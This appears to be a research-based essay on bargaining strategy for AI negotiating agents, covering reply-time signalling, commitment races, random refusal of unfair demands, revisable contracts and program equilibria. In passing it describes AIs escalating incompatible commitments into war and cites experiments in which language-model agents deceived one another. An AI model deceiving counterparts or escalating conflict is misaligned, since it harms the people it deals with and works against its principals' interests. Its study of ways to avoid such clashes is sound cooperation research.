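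On average, buyers neither gained nor lost by responding slowly. Sellers accepted slow buyers' offers more often, but if the negotiation continued, it was more likely to fail. For items listed below $29, however, doubling the buyer's delay cut the chance of a sale by 3.5 percentage points, from about 60%. Fong and Waisman suggest that buyers leave when a seller is slow because they can go elsewhere more easily than sellers can, while sellers facing a slow buyer prefer to accept the offer.

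Several findings fit Cramton's model. Sellers with high prices for their kind of item took longer to respond, as did buyers who had opened with low offers. Delays of more than six hours had less effect when the original offer had arrived between midnight and 5 a.m. People seem to read less into a delay when there is an obvious innocent reason for it.

Fong and Waisman don't claim to have shown that people delay on purpose. They could not see when a person first read an offer, what the two sides wrote to each other, or whether a buyer had found the same item on another site. A delay might also reflect patience rather than a low valuation. The model predicts agreement after at most two offers, yet 13.7% of the successful negotiations took three or more. The method needs an earlier negotiation for comparison, so the estimates exclude people bargaining on eBay for the first time. Laboratory evidence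 is mixed, and Fong and Waisman cite a 2001 experiment by Joydeep Srivastava that rejected the idea that people use delay to infer valuations in this way.

### Ransom negotiations

Delay had a clearer effect on price in a setting with much higher stakes. In *Pirates of the Mediterranean*, Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) studied thousands of captives ransomed from Barbary pirates between 1575 and 1692. Longer delays lowered the ransoms, and much of the effect came from what the delay signalled to the captors.

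Fong and Waisman explain that the ransom study handled the problem of cause and effect by using distances between the captives' home towns, the cities where the rescue teams were based, and the ports the teams sailed from. A captive from a remote town might wait longer for reasons unrelated to how much the family could pay.

The records cover only captives whose ransom was eventually paid, so they can't show how many negotiations failed because a rescue team waited too long. The eBay data do show deals lost to delay. The captors also had few other people who might pay for a captive's release, whereas an eBay buyer can usually find another seller. An agent buying from a seller with many customers should expect results closer to those on eBay.

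### How a slow reply can show weakness

A long pause can also mean that the other side found an offer tempting. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) found that both buyers and sellers on eBay took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. The paper found almost the same pattern in experimental data from eBay, which suggests that the size of the offer caused the difference. People decide more slowly when their options are close in value, so a seller who takes all afternoon to refuse an offer of 230 may have nearly accepted it.

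A buyer who understood this should press a slow seller harder, but the eBay buyers made fewer counter-offers to sellers who rejected slowly, much as in Fong and Waisman's results. The link between offer size and reply time was also only half as strong for rejections as for acceptances. Rejections matter more here because an acceptance ends the bargaining, so sellers revealed less useful information than they might have.

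*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) tested in the laboratory whether people exploit this kind of hesitation. A seller named a price for a voucher whose value, between 0 and 100, only the buyer knew. If the buyer refused, the seller could name a second price, but both sides' payoffs then fell by 20%. Buyers took longer to refuse when they were giving up a larger gain. For example, a buyer whose voucher was worth 60 took longer to refuse a price of 40 than a buyer whose voucher was worth 50.

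In one experiment, 66 participants saw buyers' rejections alongside their reply times. They asked for more from buyers who had been slow to reply, and earned 14.1 units on average, compared with 11.6 for the original sellers, who had not seen the times.

The second experiment, with 90 participants, was closer to ordinary bargaining. Sellers could tell when the buyer had decided, but nobody drew their attention to it. When reply times were visible from the start, sellers didn't use them and buyers didn't try to hide them. Other participants first bargained with the times hidden, then read one new line saying the seller would see when the buyer had decided. In this group, sellers asked for more after slow rejections, and buyers decided faster. After a rejected first offer, these sellers earned 13.7, compared with 10.7 for sellers in the same half of the experiment who could not see the times.

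Speeding up didn't fully protect the buyers, because their reply times still reflected their values. People who hurry also make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 179 people who bargain, 44% said they pay attention to how long the other side takes to reply.

The effect also appears in longer negotiations. In *The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining* (Chen, Zhao and Thonemann, 2023), retailers proposed prices to suppliers who knew their own production costs. When retailers could see how long suppliers took to answer, they opened with lower prices and ended up paying less. This leak of information raised the two sides' combined profit, but retailers earned more and suppliers earned less.

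A slow reply thus signals a strong bargaining position in Cramton's model, but in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments it signals that the buyer was tempted. This is partly because Cramton's parties lose value with every day that passes, so only those with little to gain can tolerate a long delay. The buyer in the laboratory game lost nothing by waiting a few extra seconds, so the wait could not prove patience and mainly showed how hard the buyer found the choice. An agent should therefore consider what its counterpart loses by delaying before it interprets the delay.

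### Setting reply times for software

All this evidence comes from people, but a program's delays could give it away too. A reasoning model that writes more before a close decision than before an easy one will take longer to answer a tempting offer. A counterpart that has negotiated with thousands of copies of the same agent could learn this pattern much better than any eBay buyer. Fong and Waisman mention an agent, trained on the same eBay data, that already takes the opponent's delay as an input.

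The simplest protection is a fixed reply time. The agent decides whenever it is ready, but its answer always goes out after the same interval. Konovalov and Krajbich hid reply times in their experiments this way, showing every decision after 11 seconds. They chose roughly the shortest limit that would seldom rush anyone, and fewer than 2% of decisions exceeded it. A builder could record how long an agent takes across many simulated negotiations and set the interval just above nearly all of those times.

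But a long interval can lose deals. Suppose a seller's agent usually needs 5 minutes and occasionally 40, so the builder has it send every reply after 40 minutes. Fong and Waisman's estimates imply that, among eBay sellers who replied within 5.4 hours, an eightfold increase in delay would reduce the chance of a sale from about 31% to 28.5%. Buyers may expect something different from software, perhaps an answer in seconds, so a builder should measure this loss instead of relying on the eBay figure.

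An agent can often avoid the choice by thinking before the offer arrives. While the buyer is considering a price of 260, the seller's agent can work out which counter-offers it would accept and what it would say to the others. When a bid of 240 comes in, the agent only has to look up its answer. Cotet and colleagues take their results as evidence that people don't plan their replies this way, but a program can. It can then send every reply after the same short interval, however hard the decision was.

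Some decisions will still take longer, especially when the agent has to ask its principal. If it replies late only on those, the other side can infer from a slow reply that the decision was close. The agent can hide this by also sending some easy replies late. If 5% of its decisions need the principal and it delays another 5% at random, only half of its slow replies will involve close decisions. It could also announce before talks begin that it will answer every offer at 5 p.m. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest something similar for employers, who might tell a job candidate in advance when to expect a decision.

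A fixed schedule also prevents the agent from using delay to look strong. On eBay the agent would lose little by this, since slow buyers got no better price on average and slow sellers gained $0.74. It could lose more where the other side has nobody else to deal with, as in the ransom negotiations.

The waiting rule should also include the chance of losing the deal altogether. In the earlier rival-bid example, the buyer should wait if the risk of pre-emption is below 27%. If there is also a 4% chance that the seller tires of waiting and sells to someone else, leaving the buyer with nothing, that limit falls to 22%.

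## Answering a rival that has already committed

A buyer that thinks for too long may find that the seller has already committed to a price of 280. Accepting gives the buyer 20 of the surplus of 100 and refusing gives it nothing, so the waiting rule was based on the assumption that it would accept. But the seller may have chosen such a high price only because it expected the buyer to reason this way.

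### The commitment races problem

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat, unless a reputation for giving in would hurt it enough later. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to yield without retaliating. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can take most of the surplus, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

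Both negotiators would do better if they learned more before committing. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain while they keep passing, but each would rather end the game one turn before the other does. In a commitment race, the same pressure can lead an AI to bind itself before it has thought enough to choose well.

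Kokotajlo was tentative about these claims and did not predict disaster. He thought the danger was greater for AI than for people, because software can make firmer and more visible commitments and may be less vulnerable to retaliation. One commenter objected that an agent whose commitments are binding should be more reluctant to make them, since it gives up more flexibility. Kokotajlo agreed that agents have to balance commitment against flexibility, but he expected the race to push each side to commit sooner than would be best for both.

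"First" here refers to what each side has learned about the other, not to when it commits. Suppose the buyer commits on Monday and the seller on Wednesday. If the buyer studied the seller's program on Sunday and predicted that it would commit to 280, the buyer will have chosen its own limit to fit that prediction. The seller has then moved first, even though it committed two days later.

Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with two AIs that each resolve to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but differ slightly on what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, discover the difference and end up at war.

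The two rules agree on how to divide the price of a machine, but they can differ widely in other cases. Suppose two AIs share 100 hours on a computer. The first could use all 100 hours, while the second has only 50 hours of work. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 67 and the second 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If the first holds out for 67 and the second for 50, they will fail to agree even though each asks only for what it thinks is fair.

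### Deliberately not looking

When commitments are certain to hold, an agent can avoid a clash by checking whether its rival has already committed. Checking clearly helps if the rival chose its demand without considering whether anyone would check. But if the seller knows that the buyer will check and then choose its best response, the seller has a reason to commit to demanding 280.

Suppose the buyer instead fixes its limit at 250 without looking, and sellers can see this. A seller that is still free can do no better than agree, so the buyer gets 50. A seller that has already committed to 280 can't agree, so the buyer gets nothing. If r is the chance that the seller has already committed, the buyer gets 50 × (1 − r) on average by not looking. It gets 20 by looking, whether or not the seller has committed, because a free seller would exploit a buyer that looks. The buyer should therefore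 avoid looking if r is below 60%.

As with any commitment, the seller has to know about it. Otherwise the seller may commit to 280 and expect the buyer to yield. Kokotajlo also pointed out that refusing to look is much like a commitment, because the agent binds itself to act on what it already believes and hopes the other side will adapt. If both sides refuse to look, each chooses its demand without seeing the other's, like Schelling's two bargainers whose letters crossed in the post.

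He later suggested a milder version, in which an agent keeps thinking but doesn't predict what aggressive rivals will do until it has worked out how to answer them. The buyer's agent could spend the first day on market prices, its principal's needs and what a fair split would be. This is harder when the most useful fact is about the rival. For example, a buyer that investigates the seller's other bids will probably learn something about the price the seller will insist on.

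### Refusing unfair demands at random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theory and AI researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two sides are dividing 10 and a fair share is 5. If the other side demands 6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability just under 5/6. The other side then gets just under 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5. Committing earlier doesn't help it, because the probability depends only on the demand.

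The table gives the highest acceptance rate at which each demand stops being profitable. In practice the agent would accept slightly less often.

| Demand | Accept | Demander expects | Refuser expects | Refuser would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

The refusals achieve nothing against an opponent that never adapts. The refuser loses 0.67 on a demand of 6, 0.75 on a demand of 8 and 0.44 on a demand of 9, and the loss is greatest, at about 0.86, when the demand is close to 7. Refusing every unfair demand would be even worse, because the refuser would then get nothing from such opponents.

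Refusing at random does better than accepting everything if enough opponents adapt to the agent's policy. Suppose some opponents know the policy and choose their best demand against it, while the rest always demand 8. An agent that accepts everything gets 1 from the opponents who adapt, because they demand 9, and 2 from the rest. An agent that refuses at random gets an average of 5 from those who adapt and 1.25 from the rest. Random refusal is therefore better on average if more than about 16% of opponents adapt.

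#### What the agent has to know

To set the right acceptance probability, the agent needs to know what the demand is worth to the other side. In the machine example, if the seller's limit is 200, a price of 280 gives the seller 80 of the 100 surplus. A fair share is 50, so the buyer should accept just under 62.5% of the time. If the seller's limit is 240, the same price gives the seller 40 of a surplus of 60. A fair share is then 30, and the buyer could accept nearly 75% of the time. A buyer that can't tell the two sellers apart has to use the lower rate, because at 75% the first seller would expect 60 from asking for 280, which is more than its fair share. The buyer therefore refuses the second seller more often than it would if it knew that seller's limit.

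The agent can refuse less often if a failed deal also hurts the other side. Suppose the seller would lose 40 if the talks collapsed, perhaps because it had already turned away other customers. The agent could then accept a demand for 80 just under 75% of the time and still make the demand unprofitable.

An acceptance rate just below the limit may not deter sellers if other buyers are more compliant. Suppose half of all buyers accept any price up to 300, the other half refuse at random, and sellers can't tell which is which. A demand for 80 earns the seller 80 from the first half and about 50 from the second, an average of 65, so sellers will keep making it. To stop them, the refusing buyers would have to accept less than 25% of the time, and the buyers who never refuse would share the benefit. An agent that refuses at random should therefore make itself recognisable, so that sellers can treat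 it differently.

The seller can also apply the same reasoning and ignore the buyer's policy when it sets its price, expecting that buyers will eventually learn to accept. If the buyer and the seller each wait for the other to adapt, 37.5% of their deals will keep failing.

#### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Random refusal grew out of an idea Yudkowsky set out in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent can safely accept less than its fair share as long as the other side also gets less than it would from a fair deal. In his example, one agent considers it fair for both to get 12, and each gets 8 if they fail to cooperate. That agent should refuse a bargain that gives it 9 and the other 14, since accepting would encourage others to propose the same. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because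 the other agent gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness and both get more than 8.

In the dispute over computer time, the AI that considers 50 hours fair could accept the demand for 67 hours just under three quarters of the time. Its rival would then get just under 50 hours on average. They would still clash about one time in four, but their disagreement over fairness would no longer make conflict certain.

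In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other considers fair for it. The first AI would get 50 hours and the second 33, with 17 hours left idle. This avoids conflict and wastes less than random refusal does on average. But each side's claim then affects only what its opponent gets. The first AI could claim 90 hours, cutting the second to 10, and still get 50. Yudkowsky wanted each step away from fairness to leave the side that insisted on it at least slightly worse off.

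A buyer and a seller can't easily waste part of a price, since whatever one loses the other gains. They could instead waste some of the deal's value by trading a smaller quantity or delaying delivery. Refusing deals at random has the same effect on average, but the loss falls entirely on the deals that fail.

### Whether the reply works in general

In these examples, the surplus is known and at least one agent has a clear idea of a fair share. Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He did not see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general method of making decisions, even an informal one. He thought it just as plausible that agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem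 he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) extends the 2013 idea to games with any number of players and actions. Each player starts with a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The extension covers far more than dividing a sum of money, but it takes each player's idea of fairness as given, so it doesn't settle whose idea should prevail.

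Kokotajlo replied to Yudkowsky that agents worthy of the word "rational" would probably handle committed rivals well, but he was not confident that people would build such agents. A designer would probably choose a standard theory of rational choice, in which each agent makes the best response to what the others do, because it works well for an agent acting alone and in many settings with several agents. An AI could also learn the habit of best-responding early, from its surroundings, and already be in a commitment race by the time it was able to improve on that habit.

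Kokotajlo and Dai also disagreed about how reassuring human experience is. Dai observed that people often give in to threats, so an AI that learned from them might do the same. Kokotajlo replied that most families would pay a ransom, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Commercial negotiators have some similar protection, since courts can void a contract signed under duress and a marketplace can ban a seller. These rules do little about a seller that simply insists on a high price.

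### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a more recent reply, argues that agents don't have to rush. It considers superintelligent AIs that are too far apart to communicate and can learn about each other only by simulation. Such an AI can take its time, commit, and only then look at what the other has committed to. It has to stop thinking before it looks, or before it has used so much computing power that the other can no longer simulate it, but neither deadline is urgent.

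Two AIs that commit without looking can still make incompatible demands, so the proposal includes a way to limit the damage. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If they start with 50% each, both end up with 47% after all the penalties have taken effect. Without the extra half-point penalty, an AI could claim 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from a timid opponent and 49% from a firm one, which is the most the firm one would have let it have anyway.

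The loss grows quickly with the size of the disagreement. Under the same rule, two claims of 55% leave each side with 35%, and two claims of 60% leave each with 20%. If both claim two thirds, neither gets anything. The proposal therefore depends on the two AIs guessing each other's ideas of fairness quite closely.

#### The flaw its author found

The day after posting the argument, its author lowered the estimated chance that it worked to 75%, because an AI that was still thinking might accidentally imagine its rival accurately and learn what the rival would demand before the AI was ready to commit. Three days later the author found a more serious problem.

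Suppose the buyer has committed to refuse any price above 250. It could add an exception for a seller that committed to 280 before it could have known about the exception. The buyer then gets 20 from such sellers instead of nothing. No seller would commit to 280 because of the exception, since a seller that knew about it would not qualify. Adding it therefore looks like a pure gain, but if buyers generally add it, sellers that commit early without knowing about it do well, and the race to commit early starts again. After this, the author defended the proposal mainly as a way to stop small disagreements from becoming disasters.

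A commenter offered another reason to refuse, arguing that the buyer's refusal is directed at whoever decided to create an unyielding seller, even if the seller itself can no longer change. If the people behind aggressive programs hide their programs' origins, the commenter argued, buyers will start to distrust every unyielding program, and hiding will stop working. The author thought this might be right, since even a simple agent might be able to anticipate some of a more complex agent's reasoning.

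The argument from patience has another weakness in ordinary bargaining. A buyer that finishes thinking before it looks at the seller's commitment can't be swayed by it, but can still make an incompatible one. If the seller commits to 280 on Wednesday and the buyer commits to 250 on Friday without looking, there is no sale. The seller may also have found another customer by Friday. Both risks grow with each day the buyer spends thinking, so the buyer still needs the waiting rule.

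### Making a clash less harmful

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda that treats the problem as still open. In its example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. An AI could promise to drop its demand if it discovers that its rival's demand is incompatible. But it might keep its demand unconditional, reasoning that a rival that knew of such a promise would demand more.

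The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore concentrates on reducing the harm from a clash without changing what anyone demands. It calls such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change in how the parties bargain that leaves them all better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might keep their demands but agree that if bargaining fails, they will accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A buyer insisting on 250 and a seller insisting on 280 could agree in advance that the buyer will rent the machine for a month if neither gives way. If the rental is worth 10 to each, both get 10 instead of nothing, and neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair price.

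However, improving what both sides get if talks fail can encourage higher demands. Suppose the seller thinks 30% of buyers would accept 280 and the rest would insist on 250. Asking for 280 then earns the seller 24 on average, compared with 50 from asking for 250. If a failed negotiation instead left each side with 40, asking for 280 would earn 52 on average and become the better choice.

A buyer should therefore agree to the arrangement only if the seller's price would have been the same without the buyer's agreement. To check this, the buyer needs to know what the seller would have done if the buyer had not agreed. In the 2024 theoretical result that the Center on Long-Term Risk mainly builds on, agents can verify this precisely. The agenda lists as an open question whether agents can do without such verification.

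### What an ordinary negotiator can use

Most software negotiators can't read or simulate each other in this way. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that commitments conditional on other agents' commitments require the agents to reveal their strategies or source code. This may be impractical, and different implementations may be incompatible. An ordinary seller also can't check whether a buyer's agent has looked at the seller's price or will refuse exactly 37.5% of the time.

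Random refusal can still work without any of this if the same parties deal with each other often, because sellers can learn from the results. Suppose a company's agent expects 100 negotiations with sellers who all start by committing to 280. If it always accepts, it gains 20 per negotiation, or 2,000 in total. If it refuses at random, it averages 12.5 per negotiation until the sellers adapt and 50 after that, so it earns more overall if they adapt within the first 80 negotiations. When a principal is buying a single machine from a seller it will never meet again, refusing at random lowers the expected gain from 20 to 12.5, so the agent should accept.

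The agent should settle this policy before the talks begin, because accepting a final price of 280 will always look better once the seller has offered it. It should also try to find out why the seller is holding firm. If the machine costs the seller 275, the seller isn't trying to exploit anyone, and refusing its price won't get it to ask for 250. Refusal can work if the seller raised its price after discovering that this buyer always accepts, since that seller can learn to lower it again.

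Deliberate ignorance is possible in a limited form. A builder could have one program read the seller's messages and pass on facts such as delivery dates, but hold back any demand until the negotiating agent has set its own limit. This helps keep the seller's first number from influencing that limit. It deters the seller only if the seller knows about the arrangement and believes it is real.

A seller may also be able to simulate a buyer's agent without seeing its code. If the agent runs on a publicly available language model, the seller can bargain with that model thousands of times and look for the highest price it tends to accept. Keeping the agent's instructions private makes these simulations less accurate. A builder who uses random refusal should also draw the random number outside the model, because a language model asked to refuse 37.5% of the time may follow a pattern that the seller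 can learn.

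## Choosing commitments that can be revised

When the risk of pre-emption is high, the buyer may have to commit before it has finished thinking. It can still choose a form of commitment that lets it correct a mistake later. But a seller who expects the buyer to revise its demand has a reason to refuse that demand, so the buyer has to judge each form by who can trigger a revision as well as by how much loss the revision would prevent.

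### Paying to leave a contract

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed contracts that either side can leave, without giving a reason, by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The two sides can set the penalties anywhere from zero, where the contract binds nobody, to a level high enough that nobody will ever leave.

If a contract lets either side leave by paying a penalty, an agent short of time can sign it on a rough estimate, do the careful calculation afterwards, and pay to leave if the result is bad. Signing also stops the seller from committing to a higher price in the meantime, unless the seller pays its own penalty to leave.

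Suppose the buyer signs for the machine at 240 before checking whether it fits the production line. There is a 25% chance that it doesn't fit and is then worth only 160 to the buyer. Under a binding contract the buyer gains 60 or loses 80, an average gain of 25. If the buyer can pay the seller 10 to cancel, its average gain is 42.5. The seller's average gain falls from 40 to 32.5, so it will want a higher price. At 252, the buyer expects 33.5 and the seller 41.5, and both do better than under the binding contract at 240. The improvement comes from cancelling the sale when the machine is worth less to the buyer than to the seller.

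In an example from Sandholm and Lesser, neither side knows what later offers it will get. A contractor needs a task done and may later find someone else to do it for anything from 0 to 100, with every price equally likely. A contractee could do the task but may later find other work paying anything from 0 to 110. On average, the contractor can expect to pay 50 elsewhere and the contractee to earn 55, so no price suits both if the contract is binding. If they instead agree on 52.5 and either can leave by paying a penalty (30 for the contractor, 20 for the contractee), with the contractee deciding first, the contractor's average net cost is about 45.8 and the contractee's average income about 61.7. Both do better than they would expect to without a contract.

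The contractee should sometimes stay even when leaving looks better. An outside offer of 80 would be worth 60 after the penalty, more than the contract's 52.5. But there is a 22.5% chance that the contractor will leave, which would let the contractee collect a penalty of 30 and still take the outside offer. Staying is therefore worth about 65 on average, and the contractee should leave only for an offer above 87. As a result, some contracts survive when the two sides would gain more in total by ending them. Sandholm and Lesser prove that a well-chosen pair of penalties still does at least as well as a binding contract whenever the possible outside offers have limits.

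If both sides decide at the same time whether to leave the contract, each would like to announce its decision last, because if the other side leaves, it can pretend it had meant to stay and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both sides send their decisions in encrypted form and exchange the keys only afterwards. They also suggest penalties that rise with time, which stop agents from leaving and re-signing in endless loops. A rising penalty suits an agent that expects to find most of its mistakes in the first day or two.

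An agent could also sign with three sellers and cancel two of the contracts. Sandholm and Lesser count this as an advantage, because the agent needn't wait for one seller's answer before approaching the next. But the two sellers whose contracts are cancelled may have turned other customers away, so they should ask for a penalty that covers the loss. Mitsubishi applied such contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

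### Why a cheap exit does not persuade

In these examples, the other side had already agreed to the price. A withdrawal penalty helps much less when the seller has not yet accepted the demand.

In the rival-bid example, the seller's fallback is equally likely to be worth 10 or 40 of the surplus of 100. The buyer could get 60 by committing at once, or an average of 75 if it knew the bid. Suppose the buyer demands 90 and arranges to forfeit 20 to a third party if it withdraws that demand. The seller answers once. If the seller refuses, the buyer can pay the 20 and ask for 60 instead, or go without a deal.

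A seller with a fallback of 40 has to refuse. The buyer hopes that a seller with a fallback of 10 will accept, but that seller can work out that the buyer would rather retreat and keep 40 than get nothing. That seller refuses too, because refusing gets it 40 instead of 10. The buyer nets 40 from either seller, 20 less than if it had asked for 60 at the start.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem. As long as it is below 60, the buyer will retreat after a refusal and get 60 minus the penalty. At 60 or above, the buyer no longer gains by retreating, so the demand of 90 is effectively irrevocable and is worth only 45. The tactic fails here because the seller knows the penalty. In Crawford's model, where nobody knows in advance what backing down will cost, a demand like this could still persuade the other side.

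The buyer does better if it can retreat only on proof. It commits to demanding 90 but will accept 60 if the seller proves that it has the higher bid. A seller with the lower bid can't prove this, so it accepts the demand. The buyer averages 75, as much as if it had investigated the bid itself, without having to wait. The demand works even though the buyer faces no penalty for retreating, because a seller with the lower bid can't make it retreat.

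The seller may forge the proof, for instance by asking a friend to send a sham bid. If half the sellers with the lower bid could do this, the buyer would still average 67.5. The greater danger is that honest sellers may be unable to prove what they say, perhaps because the other customer insisted on confidentiality. If this is true of more than half the sellers with the higher bid, the buyer should simply ask for 60.

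Proof also works only for events the buyer has listed. Sandholm and Lesser compare their withdrawal penalties with contingency contracts, whose terms depend on what happens later. An agent may not know all the events that could matter, the list grows very quickly if combinations of events count, and a party may lie about an event that only it can observe. With a withdrawal penalty, nobody has to list or verify events. An agent can therefore tie its demand to proof of the one or two facts that matter most, and use a withdrawal penalty in the final contract to cover everything else.

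### Making a commitment depend on the other side's

A demand that makes an exception for proof is a simple conditional commitment. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling's 1956 essay and to a 1971 book by Howard, who studied games in which one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's.

In some games, both players need to be able to make conditional commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player commits to cooperating unconditionally, the other defects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that a one-sided commitment cannot lead to mutual cooperation in this game. Each player has to be able to promise to cooperate on condition that the other does.

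In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs could make such promises. Each program reads the other's code, cooperates if it is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by submitting a different program. But each program also defects against one that behaves identically and is written differently. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these arrangements very brittle and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing text. One program designed by Caspar Oesterheld cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Simulation-based programs respond the same way to opponents that behave the same way, but without a shared source of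 random numbers they can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to facts that only one side knows. In its example, one country offers another a division of disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and if the second country is in fact strong, it goes to war. The second country could prevent this by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack by surprise. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war.

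With conditional disclosure, the strong country reveals its strength only to a program already committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments like this can support any outcome that wastes nothing, provided each side gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The seller of the machine might similarly worry that proof of the rival bid could reveal the other customer's name. Its program could release the proof only to a buyer's program committed to paying 240 on seeing it and using it for nothing else.

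DiGiovanni and Clifton's program also discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1%, a side that departs from the arrangement can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The practical obstacles are larger, because each side must show that the code it shared actually governs its behaviour, and reading the code may expose the facts the program was meant to protect. One suggestion is to put copies of both agents in a sealed environment that reports only their decisions and deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton said in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution had the transparency their scheme needs.

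Even full transparency would not settle who gets the larger share. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every equilibrium in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when programs play the game, however much of each other's code they can see. So in Chicken, either driver can still be the one who swerves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies what happens when two such programs aim for different equilibria and clash. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites experiments in which language-model agents sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived, even though they could read each other's programs.

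### Waiting before a commitment binds

Two sides can also clash because each commits before hearing of the other's commitment, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters crossed. The Boomerang protocol is a proposal to prevent this. Both sides commit through a shared service, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which records the time of each commitment. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed waiting period, and until then the side that made it can withdraw.

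Before the period ends, each side files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Anyone who learns that decision early can cancel the commitment, so a side can't gain by announcing that it has already decided. Only the side that committed later can make its decision depend on the other side's.

Suppose the seller commits to a price of 280 at 9:00, and the buyer, who hasn't heard, commits at 9:05 to paying no more than 250. If both commitments were binding immediately, there would be no sale. Under the protocol, the buyer can file a decision to withdraw its commitment if the seller doesn't withdraw its own. The buyer then buys at 280 and gains 20. Another rule lets the two replace hasty commitments with a better deal. For example, the buyer might offer 285 if the seller also installs the machine, which is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 2. The buyer would then gain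 35, and the seller would gain 83 instead of 80, so the seller has reason to drop its original demand.

One critic objected that the side that commits second could always have given in instead, and that the side that commits first would rather bind itself immediately than risk its advantage. The reply was that the first side keeps its advantage because its commitment becomes final before the other's. The author explained that the protocol is for a second side that committed only because it hadn't yet heard about the first side's commitment, and also wanted to help agents that had committed without time to consider the consequences.

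This reply answers one objection to the protocol but concedes another. If the first side keeps its advantage, both sides still have a reason to publish an aggressive demand before they have thought much about it. The protocol reduces the damage from this race to publish first but still rewards the winner. It also fails if a side can bind itself just as easily elsewhere, a problem the author considered the hardest part of the proposal.

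### Delay after a disagreement

A compulsory wait can also help two parties share what they know. *Optimal Delay in Committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2012) studies two members who must choose between two options, such as firms adopting a common industry standard. Each member has a favourite, but sometimes one option is better for both, and sometimes their interests conflict. Each knows whether its own favourite is better for both. If it isn't, the member can't tell whether the other's favourite is better for both or their interests conflict.

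A member in this position will insist on its favourite if it thinks conflict is more likely than not. A member who knows that its favourite is better for both will also insist, so nobody can tell the two apart by their votes. Damiano and colleagues prove that in that case, without side payments, no procedure can make both members better off than a coin toss would.

Now suppose that when both members insist, they have to wait before the coin toss. If the wait is bad enough, an unsure member gives way at once, while a member who knows its favourite is right still insists. The more likely an unsure member thinks conflict is, the worse the wait must be. Let L be what a member loses by getting the wrong option instead of a coin toss. The loss from waiting must be at least half of L if an unsure member thinks conflict is 60% likely, twice L at 75%, and eight times L at 90%. If both members believe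 that the wait will be enforced, they never have to go through it.

However, once the two members have disagreed, both would like to cancel the wait, so a very long wait isn't credible. When only short waits are possible, the best procedure can have several rounds and a deadline. Unsure members alternate between being as willing as possible to give way in one round and refusing to give way in the next, and any who still haven't given way do so in the last round. If conflict is too likely, the members should toss the coin immediately.

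The buyer and seller could use this rule to choose a standard for the machine's control software. Using it in a dispute over price would only waste time, because no price is best for both of them.

### Possibilities that come to mind later

A commitment may also be wrong because the agent never considered some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) asks what such an agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. The paper starts from an updateless agent, which chooses a plan at the outset and keeps to it even when later observations make a different action look better.

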